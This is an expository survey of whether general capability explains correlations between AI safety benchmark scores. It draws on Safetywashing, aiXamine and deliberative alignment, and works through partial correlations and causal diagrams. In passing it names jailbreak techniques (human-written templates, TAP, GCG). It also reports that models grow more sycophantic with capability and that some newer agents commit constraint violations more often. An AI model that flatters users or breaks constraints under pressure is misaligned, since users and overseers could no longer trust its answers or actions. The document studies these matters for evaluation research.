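# General capability as a confounder in apparent links between AI safety properties

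## How general capability can link two safety scores

AI safety researchers try to improve particular safety properties of AI models, such as truthfulness or resistance to inputs designed to make them fail, and usually measure each property with its own set of tests. Across many models, the scores for different safety properties often rise together. Differences in general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill, can produce this pattern. A more capable model may do better on two safety tests even if neither property affects the other, so the pattern alone does not show that progress on one property helps the other.

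Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and combined the results into nine scores. Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness had a correlation of 0.75 across those models. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no linear relation.) Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has reworded the input to cause a mistake. Out-of-distribution robustness is the same ability when the input is merely unlike what the model usually sees; the test for it rewrote ordinary sentences in Shakespearean or biblical style and added typos. The two abilities are similar, so their correlation is not very surprising. The correlation of 0.73 between hallucination and code security is more surprising, because the hallucination score mostly measures whether a model gets facts right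 and stays faithful to a text, while the code score measures whether its programs are free of exploitable flaws. It is hard to see how learning to avoid command injection, for example, would stop a model from inventing a date. Deniz and colleagues attribute both correlations to gains in core capabilities.

Two safety scores can be linked because both are calculated from accuracy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports results for eleven small models that answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark whose wrong options are common misconceptions, and stated their confidence as a number. Their calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The smallest Qwen2.5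 model answered 22.4% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.631, while the largest answered 78.5% correctly and had an error of 0.129. Ranking all eleven models by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by calibration (the rank correlation, calculated from Shen's figures, is 0.98).

The more truthful of these models had lower calibration error because they were right more often, not because they knew their own limits better. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model, so small and large models were about equally sure of themselves, but the large ones gave more correct answers. A model that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.68 if it is right 22% of the time, and of 0.12 if it is right 78% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, one of the larger models, had a calibration error of only 0.068 on a set of school science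 questions, yet its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance.

A safety score can also partly measure capability itself. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examines models that write plans of action for physical agents such as robots. The share of safe plans is roughly the product of how well the model plans and how far it takes safety into account. Among the open-source models in the scaling analysis, planning ability grew with size while the safety component stayed between 38% and 57%. The larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans could be carried out.

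Several other safety properties come up often in this literature. Refusal of harmful requests is a model's tendency to decline to help with something dangerous. Jailbreak robustness is whether the model still refuses when the user disguises the request. Over-refusal is the tendency to wrongly decline harmless requests that look risky. Privacy is the tendency not to reveal personal information, including information from the training data. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as how well a system follows the goals of its operators. Scores for these properties do not all rise and fall together. In Deniz and colleagues' data, models with stronger jailbreak robustness tended to be worse at answering harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39), and privacy had an average correlation of only 0.13, ignoring sign, with the other scores.

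### The general capability factor

Researchers usually estimate general capability with principal component analysis. The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test with fixed scoring), with every column rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, and a model's value on it can serve as its capability score. Ren and colleagues computed their capability scores this way. The second component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most among those uncorrelated with the first.

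How much the first component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the first component weights them equally and accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Ten unrelated benchmarks would give 10%. Ten benchmarks with a common correlation of 0.73 would give 76%.

Current benchmarks are close to that second figure. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. (A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models.) The median was 0.79 within a category such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Factor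 analysis is similar to principal component analysis but models only the variation the tests share. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In a one-factor model, a loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor.

Other estimates of this share differ because they use different models and tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance across 77 base models. They counted TruthfulQA as a capability benchmark, which suggests that the line between capability and safety benchmarks is blurred. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a larger dataset with more missing scores and puts the first component at about half the variance, with positive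 weights on all the leading benchmarks.

Part of the agreement between tests comes from differences in the models' release dates. A table that mixes models from 2019 with models from 2025 will show high correlations almost whatever the tests measure, since the old models do badly at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. It still explained 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's trend over release dates, so those trends don't fully account for the factor. Krakauer also found the factor weaker among recent models. It explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, on a set of four benchmarks, and 64% for those released from September 2024 on. But those groups held only eight and four models, far too few to establish a decline, and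 the factor analysis of 156 models is a better guide to the factor's present strength.

Ready-made capability scores are available for day-to-day use. One of them, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, places models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses overlapping results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Flaws in the benchmarks carry over to the score. For example, if a developer trains a model with particular benchmarks in mind, the model's score will rise by more than its real capability.

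A first component summarises correlations between scores but does not show what causes them. Krakauer borrows a distinction from the study of human intelligence, between a general factor as a statistical regularity and a general factor as a single underlying ability that makes the scores agree. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark table. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want models that do everything. A smaller second component, which seems to reflect one developer's priorities, is slight evidence for the contingent world.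 In that world, a developer's budget might be the link between two safety scores.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams help distinguish these possibilities. In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Capability could occupy any of three positions in such a diagram.

A confounder is a common cause of two other variables. In the diagram truthfulness ← capability → robustness, capability raises both scores, so they correlate even though neither affects the other. Work that improved only truthfulness would therefore not change robustness.

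A mediator lies on the path from one variable to another. Suppose that training a model to check its claims improves its general reasoning, and that better reasoning makes it harder to fool. Capability is then a mediator (truthfulness training → capability → robustness), and the truthfulness training does improve robustness.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives a medical example in which smoking and preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, can both lead to renal disease. A study confined to patients with renal disease may therefore find a relation between the two that does not hold among pregnant women at large. For AI models, the collider could be leaderboard rank (truthfulness → leaderboard rank ← robustness). A highly ranked model with poor truthfulness probably ranks well because of some other strength,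 so truthfulness and robustness can appear negatively related among highly ranked models. Deniz and colleagues chose their models partly by public leaderboard rankings. If this effect is present in their data, it would tend to make positive correlations look weaker than they are.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone which diagram is right. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference from observational data, notes that confounding, mediation and selection on a collider can all produce the same regression coefficient. But a diagram does imply a prediction we can test. If capability is the only thing that connects two safety scores, they should be unrelated among models of equal capability.

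In the cross-model correlations above, each data point is a different model, and models from different developers differ in size, training data and post-training (the training after pretraining that shapes behaviour) all at once. A within-model comparison uses versions of one base model that differ only in a chosen intervention. Deniz and colleagues came close to this by examining how distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, affected two base models. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. A different distillation method, IDA, raised adversarial robustness on a Qwen model and lowered it moderately on a Llama model. A correlation across 121 models does not reveal these effects. Still, distillation changes many things in a model together, so even these results do not isolate the effect of one safety property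 on another. An experiment that did so would change truthfulness, for example, and little else, and then measure robustness.

### How much correlation capability alone can produce

Where only cross-model data exist, the standard tool is the partial correlation: the correlation between two variables after removing the part of each that a third variable predicts. Call the two safety scores A and B and the capability score C. Fit a straight line that predicts A from C, and keep the residuals, meaning the amounts by which each model's A lies above or below the line. Do the same for B. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, and it follows directly from the three ordinary correlations:

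$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation that capability alone would produce. If two safety scores each correlate 0.8 with capability and have no other link, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, which most readers would take for a strong relationship.

If the observed correlation is 0.75, the value for the two kinds of robustness, and each score's correlation with capability is still assumed to be 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. Before the adjustment, one score predicts 56% of the variance in the other (0.75 squared). After it, the residuals of one score predict roughly 9% of the variance in the residuals of the other.

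The answer is sensitive to the assumed figure:

| Correlation of each score with capability | Correlation from capability alone | Partial correlation when the observed value is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.32 |

If both capability correlations are about 0.87, the partial correlation is zero, and above that it becomes negative. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Deniz and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.83 for their correlation of 0.75. With both capability correlations held at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.03 at the lower limit and 0.53 at the upper limit.

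Capability can also make two properties look opposed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a family of vision-language models with 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions. From the smaller version to the larger, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. When one safety score improves with capability and the other gets worse, the product in the formula is negative.

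Negative correlations that remain after removing general capability can be partly an arithmetic artefact. When Krakauer removed the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he took this as a sign of specialisation. Much of this pattern arises because the component was close to a plain average of the five tests. The residuals therefore had to sum to nearly zero, which alone forces their average correlation to about −0.25. The same would happen to safety tests included in the capability score.

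The interpretation of a partial correlation of 0.31 depends on the causal diagram. If capability is a confounder, 0.31 is the association between the two safety scores that capability doesn't explain. If capability is a mediator, work on one property helps the other partly by raising capability. Controlling for capability removes that benefit, so 0.31 understates how much the work helps.

A correlation between safety scores has four possible explanations. Capability may be a common cause that raises many safety scores at once, or it may be the means by which models actually become safer. One safety property may directly improve another. Or developers who work on one property may also work on the others, so that the scores result from the same training recipe.

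## The view that many safety scores mostly measure capability

If capability is a common cause of many safety scores, each of those scores should correlate strongly with the capability score. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested this on dozens of safety benchmarks and found a high correlation for about half. Their study is the best evidence for the view that many safety scores mostly measure capability. Its title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. A developer who trains a larger model will usually see a higher TruthfulQA score, and could advertise the model as more truthful without doing any work on truthfulness.

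Ren and colleagues found that some of the safety scores they examined had little relation to capability, and that others got worse as capability rose. They do not argue that safety and capability are the same thing.

### The method

The capability score comes from the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. (Chat models are base models that have been trained further, after pretraining, to follow instructions and hold a conversation.) The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reading, and include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The models are open, date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, and range in size from a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion.

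The score is each model's value on the first principal component. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and the 12 weights $w_j$ have squares that add up to 1, then

$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

The average model scores 0. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored −7.56, and the best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85. Llama-3 8B (1.10) scored almost the same as Llama-2 70B (1.21), an older model with nearly nine times as many parameters, so the score doesn't depend only on size.

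The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The figure for chat models is about what one would expect from the capability benchmarks' mean correlation of 0.675 with one another, since 12 benchmarks that all correlated at that value would give 70.2%.

The next step was to put every safety benchmark on a scale where higher means safer. For attacks, this meant counting the share that failed. The capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is the rank correlation, across models, between its scores and the capability scores. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's version, which for $n$ models without ties is

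$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of 0.81 among 26 models means that a model's rank in safety typically differs from its rank in capability by four or five places.

A capability score depends on the benchmarks that go into it, so they repeated the analysis with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Where developers had not published a figure, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute and the capability score had a rank correlation of 0.965 among base models, so this check is only partly independent of the original analysis. An odd choice of capability benchmarks is unlikely to explain the high correlations, but this check can't separate capability from other things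 large training runs have in common, such as developers with more money to spend on safety.

Ren and colleagues give two reference points for a high correlation. One is the correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. The other is the mean correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.675 with a standard deviation of 0.143. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low.

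These cut-offs are conventions, and 26 models give only a rough estimate of a correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.40, and from about 0.6 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.81. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen-1.5 family.

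### Which scores follow capability

The table gives the main results for chat models. (The study prints correlations as percentages, so its 81.2% for TruthfulQA appears as 0.812.)

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| ETHICS | Makes ordinary moral judgements correctly | 0.822 | 0.816 |
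| ANLI | Judges whether one sentence follows from another, on examples chosen to fool older models | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good replies in conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 | 0.342 |
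| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American social stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.860 | −0.857 |
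| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 | −0.911 |

TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with the capability score than four of the twelve benchmarks used to calculate that score did, although TruthfulQA was not one of the twelve. One of those four, the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, had a correlation of only 0.615. A reader could not tell from the correlations alone which benchmark was about safety.

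GPQA and QuALITY are listed as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that human evaluators do not fully understand. But the distinction between safety and capability benchmarks is unclear enough that Ren and colleagues included GPQA in the capability score for the version of the study they presented at NeurIPS.

AdvGLUE tests one kind of robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to tasks from GLUE, an ordinary test of language understanding. Its correlation with capability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the corresponding GLUE tasks without the attacks. So most of the correlation was already present in the underlying tasks, and the attacks hardly changed it. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, had a lower correlation of 0.458.

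The results for jailbreaks were different. Ren and colleagues combined 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had written and shared with 410 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They also tried two automated attacks. In TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and in GCG, an optimisation procedure finds a string of characters to append to it. The correlations with capability were −0.314 for the human-written jailbreaks, −0.428 for TAP and −0.284 for GCG. With 26 models, the first correlation has a confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.1, so the safest reading is that more capable chat models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, though not necessarily worse.

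The values for WMDP are strongly negative because the benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions and counts wrong answers as safe. A correlation of −0.875 therefore means that more capable models know more biology, including the dangerous parts. It is a correlation between two knowledge tests with the sign of one reversed. The risk from this knowledge is real, but these benchmarks measure capability as much as TruthfulQA does.

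The two halves of BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks questions about people from different social groups, correlate with capability in opposite directions. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. The text does contain the answer in the disambiguated half. The correlation with capability was −0.373 for the ambiguous half and 0.768 for the disambiguated half, which makes sense because the disambiguated half is mainly a reading test. BBQ's creators presented the disambiguated half as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues use this as an example of how safetywashing can happen even when a benchmark's creators have explained its proper use.

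RuLES tests instruction following by giving a model a set of rules for a scenario and checking whether it obeys them. The correlation between RuLES scores and capability was 0.416 for simple cases, 0.235 when the user made unrelated requests, and 0.161 when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. For calibration, the correlation with capability depends on which of two common measures one uses.

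### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

Ren and colleagues suggested an explanation for why capability correlates positively with scores on ETHICS (0.822) but negatively with scores on tests of sycophancy (−0.668) and MACHIAVELLI (−0.499). ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, a form of knowledge that increases with capability. The others test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, and a model that can recognise flattery as dishonest may still flatter the user.

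This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. The result for MACHIAVELLI has the opposite sign in the conference version of the study. In that version, Ren and colleagues give correlations of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55 for its measures of power-seeking, disutility to others and ethical violations, and conclude that this behaviour improves with capability. The longer version gives −0.461, −0.499 and −0.529 for the same three measures. In both versions, a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. The sizes are so close that the most likely cause is a reversed sign in one version, though it is not clear which. Scores on this benchmark also varied very little between models, so it would be unwise to base any conclusion on it.

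The remaining finding, on sycophancy, is more solid. Its correlation with capability was −0.73 in the conference version and −0.656 for base models in the longer one. But one benchmark isn't enough to establish a general rule about propensities, and there are exceptions among both knowledge tests and propensity tests. The part of ETHICS about duties and excuses tests moral knowledge as much as the other parts do, but its correlation with capability was only 0.388, which is low by the study's own standard. TruthfulQA was meant to detect a propensity to repeat popular falsehoods, and it has one of the highest correlations.

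The format of TruthfulQA accounts for some of this. The 0.812 figure is for the multiple-choice version, where a model has to pick an answer. When chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether they were true, the correlation fell to 0.328. A model can score well on that measure by declining to answer. When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.729. Capability seems to matter most when a model has to give an answer and get it right.

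Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity. They argue that verbal reasoning is a poor way to predict which safety benchmarks correlate with capability, so researchers should measure the correlation for each new benchmark. Their main example is adversarial robustness. The verbal argument that a benchmark tests something separate from capability is equally good for ANLI and for jailbreaks, but the measurements supported it only for jailbreaks.

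### What this implies for links between safety properties

All of these correlations are between a safety score and capability. Claims that progress on one safety property helps another depend on correlations between safety scores, but Ren and colleagues included only capability benchmarks in the correlation matrices in their appendix. We can still calculate the correlation that capability alone would produce between two safety scores by multiplying each score's correlation with capability. For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, that is 0.812 × 0.822, or about 0.67.

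The table below applies the same calculation to six of the benchmarks. Every score runs from less safe to more safe.

| | ETHICS | ANLI | Jailbreaks | Sycophancy | WMDP, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.54 | −0.71 |
| ETHICS | | 0.67 | −0.26 | −0.55 | −0.72 |
| ANLI | | | −0.26 | −0.54 | −0.71 |
| Jailbreaks | | | | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy | | | | | 0.58 |

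The implied correlation between truthfulness and moral judgement is nearly as high as the 0.73 and 0.75 that Deniz and colleagues found between other pairs of safety scores. Truthfulness and resistance to sycophancy have an implied correlation of −0.54, which would look like a trade-off. It arises because larger models did better on one test and worse on the other, but someone might wrongly explain it by saying, for example, that training a model on facts makes it eager to please.

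The 0.58 in the bottom row is the strangest value. Resistance to sycophancy and lack of knowledge about biological weapons both decline as capability rises, so small models have both and the two appear to go together. This doesn't show that making a model less sycophantic would also make it less useful to a bioterrorist.

Multiplying rank correlations is an approximation. The product rule is exact for ordinary correlations if both safety scores are linearly related to capability and the parts of the scores that capability doesn't explain are uncorrelated with each other. The error is probably small here. If the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution, converting the rank correlations to ordinary ones, multiplying them and converting back gives 0.67 for TruthfulQA and ETHICS and −0.55 for TruthfulQA and sycophancy.

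It is also possible to say something that does not depend on capability being the only link. A partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1. Putting those limits into the formula for the partial correlation gives a range for the correlation between two safety scores A and B, given the correlation of each with capability C:

$$r_{AC}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

This also holds exactly for rank correlations if all three are computed on the same models. The range is 0.34 to 1.00 for TruthfulQA and ETHICS, and −0.98 to −0.11 for TruthfulQA and resistance to sycophancy. So among these 26 models, the first pair had to correlate positively and the second negatively, whatever direct effects the properties have on each other. For TruthfulQA and jailbreak resistance, the range is −0.81 to 0.30, so the correlation could be positive or negative.

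A positive correlation between two benchmarks from the top of the results table is therefore almost no evidence of synergy.

### Whether the results depend on the choice of models

The most serious objection to the study concerns its sample of models. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the same team's post summarising its findings, argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers of newer models can draw on more safety research, so a high correlation might reflect safety work that happened to arrive together with capability. The commenter added that someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability simply by including more models with strong safety training.

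One of the study's authors replied in the comments and conceded most of this, agreeing that the correlations depend on the models and the capability benchmarks and do not establish any intrinsic or causal connection. The author defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow, and said they make most sense among models with similar training, or even within a single model family.

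Several of the study's own results support the objection. Some safety scores' correlations with capability differed greatly between base and chat models. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models. For MITRE, which tests whether a model declines to help with cyberattacks, the corresponding figures were −0.196 and 0.404. Chat models have usually had some training to refuse harmful requests, and this training evidently changed how safety varied with capability, so a capabilities correlation partly reflects how developers trained the models.

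The conference version of the study used 22 chat models, and the longer version added four: the smallest Qwen-1.5, the largest Falcon, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. The strong correlations with capability changed little, from 0.83 to 0.812 for TruthfulQA and from 0.80 to 0.822 for ETHICS, but the correlation for the ambiguous half of BBQ went from 0.29 to −0.373. The capability score also changed slightly, and the scoring of BBQ may have changed too, but a reversal like this means the weak correlations deserve little trust. The claim that many safety scores follow capability is therefore better supported than the claim that any particular score is independent of it.

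Image classifiers provide the clearest case, because the sign of the correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness to attack seems to depend on which models are included. Ren and colleagues measured robustness to projected gradient descent, an attack that makes many small changes to an image's pixels, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand such attacks by training it on altered images. Across models whose adversarial training ranged from very weak to strong, the correlation was −0.418. In the conference version, they kept only models with fairly strong adversarial training, and the correlation was strongly positive.

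A likely explanation is that strong adversarial training increases robustness but reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. In a mixed group, differences in training strength have the largest effect, so the correlation is negative. Among models with similar training, better classifiers are both more accurate and more robust.

These figures are now dated. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o, then one of the best proprietary models, it scored well above every open model in their sample, with 100% on the capability benchmark COPA and 95.8% on another, PIQA. Benchmarks with scores this close to the maximum can't rank today's leading models. Safety benchmarks have the same problem. Most models already scored near 100% on MoralChoice in 2024, and its modest correlation with capability, 0.467, may reflect scores being near the maximum more than it reflects moral judgement.

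Research on newer models is narrower and mostly covers the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks but no consistent relationship with safety scores. It also found that the correlation between two safety scores was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18.

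Newer models are also not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. If the newer models were more capable, as is usual, their safety on this test can't have depended mainly on capability.

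Neither result contradicts the 2024 findings about TruthfulQA or ETHICS. The newer studies test how models behave under temptation or attack, and scores on such tests already did not rise with capability in 2024. The newer results suggest that the view in this section applies best to safety benchmarks made up of questions with right answers.

### Whether the capability score is the right one

The same commenter asked why anyone should use a principal component instead of a simple average. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* replied that an average is also a weighted sum, with equal weights, and that it is better to give more weight to benchmarks that distinguish well between models. The reply also predicted that an average would give very similar results, which is probably right. When benchmarks correlate with one another at similar levels, the first component gives them similar weights,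 and here all but one of the twelve benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the final score.

For the conference version, Ren and colleagues also removed one capability benchmark at a time and recalculated the scores. Among base models, no removal had more than a small effect on the group's scores. Among chat models, six removals had small effects, and removing BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium effect. Some individual models were more sensitive. For example, the scores of Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B changed much more than those of other base models when the mathematics benchmark was removed.

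The kind of capability matters more than the method of weighting. Ren and colleagues calculated separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense:

| Safety benchmark | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.860 | 0.770 |
| ETHICS | 0.618 | 0.831 | 0.850 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.224 | −0.378 | −0.296 |
| Sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.686 | −0.575 |
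| WMDP, biological | −0.689 | −0.950 | −0.788 |

The implied correlations have the same sign whether knowledge or mathematics is the common cause, but their sizes differ. For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, the implied correlation is 0.71 with knowledge as the cause and only 0.38 with mathematics. A researcher who controlled for mathematical ability alone would leave much of the influence of general knowledge in place, and could mistake it for a link between truthfulness and ethics. The mathematics score may also be noisier because it is based on only two benchmarks.

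Another reader of the post questioned the use of correlation itself. Ren and colleagues had suggested in a diagram that a benchmark is open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a steep slope, meaning that the score rises a lot when capability does. The reader pointed out that these are not separate facts. For ordinary correlations,

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of safety scores}}{\text{standard deviation of capability scores}}$$

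so the slope adds only information about how widely the safety scores vary. This matters because a rank correlation ignores the size of differences. If safety scores rose from 50.1% to 50.9% in perfect step with capability, the rank correlation would be 1, but nobody could sell an improvement of 0.8 points as a breakthrough. Work aimed directly at that safety property could still produce a large and visible gain. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an author agreed that the spread of scores would have been a more natural way to put the point, and explained that the team had concentrated on correlations in order to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

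### Whether a high correlation makes a benchmark useless

Ren and colleagues still see a place for TruthfulQA and similar benchmarks in safety research. On tests of dangerous knowledge, safety scores fall as capability rises, and this strong correlation makes the tests valuable for predicting what larger models will be able to do. The team's post distinguishes such diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers compete for higher scores. The criticism is aimed at hill-climbing benchmarks, because researchers may end up doing capability research under another name if improving capability is the easiest way to raise the score.

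A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either. As Ren and colleagues note, a benchmark with too few questions to detect small differences will correlate weakly with everything, including the safety property it is supposed to measure. Random error pulls correlations towards zero. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore better evidence that a test measures something distinct if the test gives similar results when repeated.

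The correlations can also change as models improve. A footnote to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy could also become more closely tied to scale. A benchmark may start out measuring a distinct problem and become a capability test once models can solve it. Ren and colleagues suspect that this happened with ANLI, whose examples were selected to make earlier language models fail.

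The phrase "mostly measures capability" covers two different situations, and a correlation of 0.812 is compatible with both. In one, the benchmark doesn't measure the safety property at all. GPQA is a fair example, since answering hard science questions is not a form of oversight. In the other, the benchmark does measure the property, and models have more of it because they are more capable. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more will mislead its users less often, which matters to them wherever the improvement came from. Ren and colleagues recognise this second case. They say it is good news if a meaningful safety measure rises strongly with capability, because the problem may largely go away as models improve.

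## The view that capability is a means by which models become safer

Some researchers treat capability as a way to make models safer. They argue that models with more knowledge produce fewer false statements, and that models with better reasoning apply their rules more accurately.

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the safety training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, as an example of how "improvements in capabilities can be leveraged to improve safety as well". OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then generated answers with the relevant safety policy in the prompt, removed the policy, and trained the model on the resulting examples, so that the model learned to recall the policy and reason about it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the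 policies scored the answers. The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy and refuses. A weaker model might have missed the trick, but a model that couldn't read the cipher couldn't have helped the user either. The model's capability therefore enabled the refusal but also created part of the risk.

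Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare a model applying safety rules to a judge applying the law, because more time to think improves the judgments but not the rules. They list four things a model needs to behave safely under attack: it must be able to tell instructions from other text, suitable rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They argue that extra reasoning helps with the last of these. If they are right, capability should help most where the rule is clear and the case is hard to recognise.

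### Two different causal claims

One claim is that scale raises capability, which then improves a safety property such as truthfulness. Another is that work on one safety property, such as robustness training, raises capability, which then improves a second property, such as truthfulness.

Only the claim about robustness training implies that one kind of safety work helps another. If scale makes models both more truthful and more robust, capability is a common cause, and both gains can be real even if work on one property does not improve the other.

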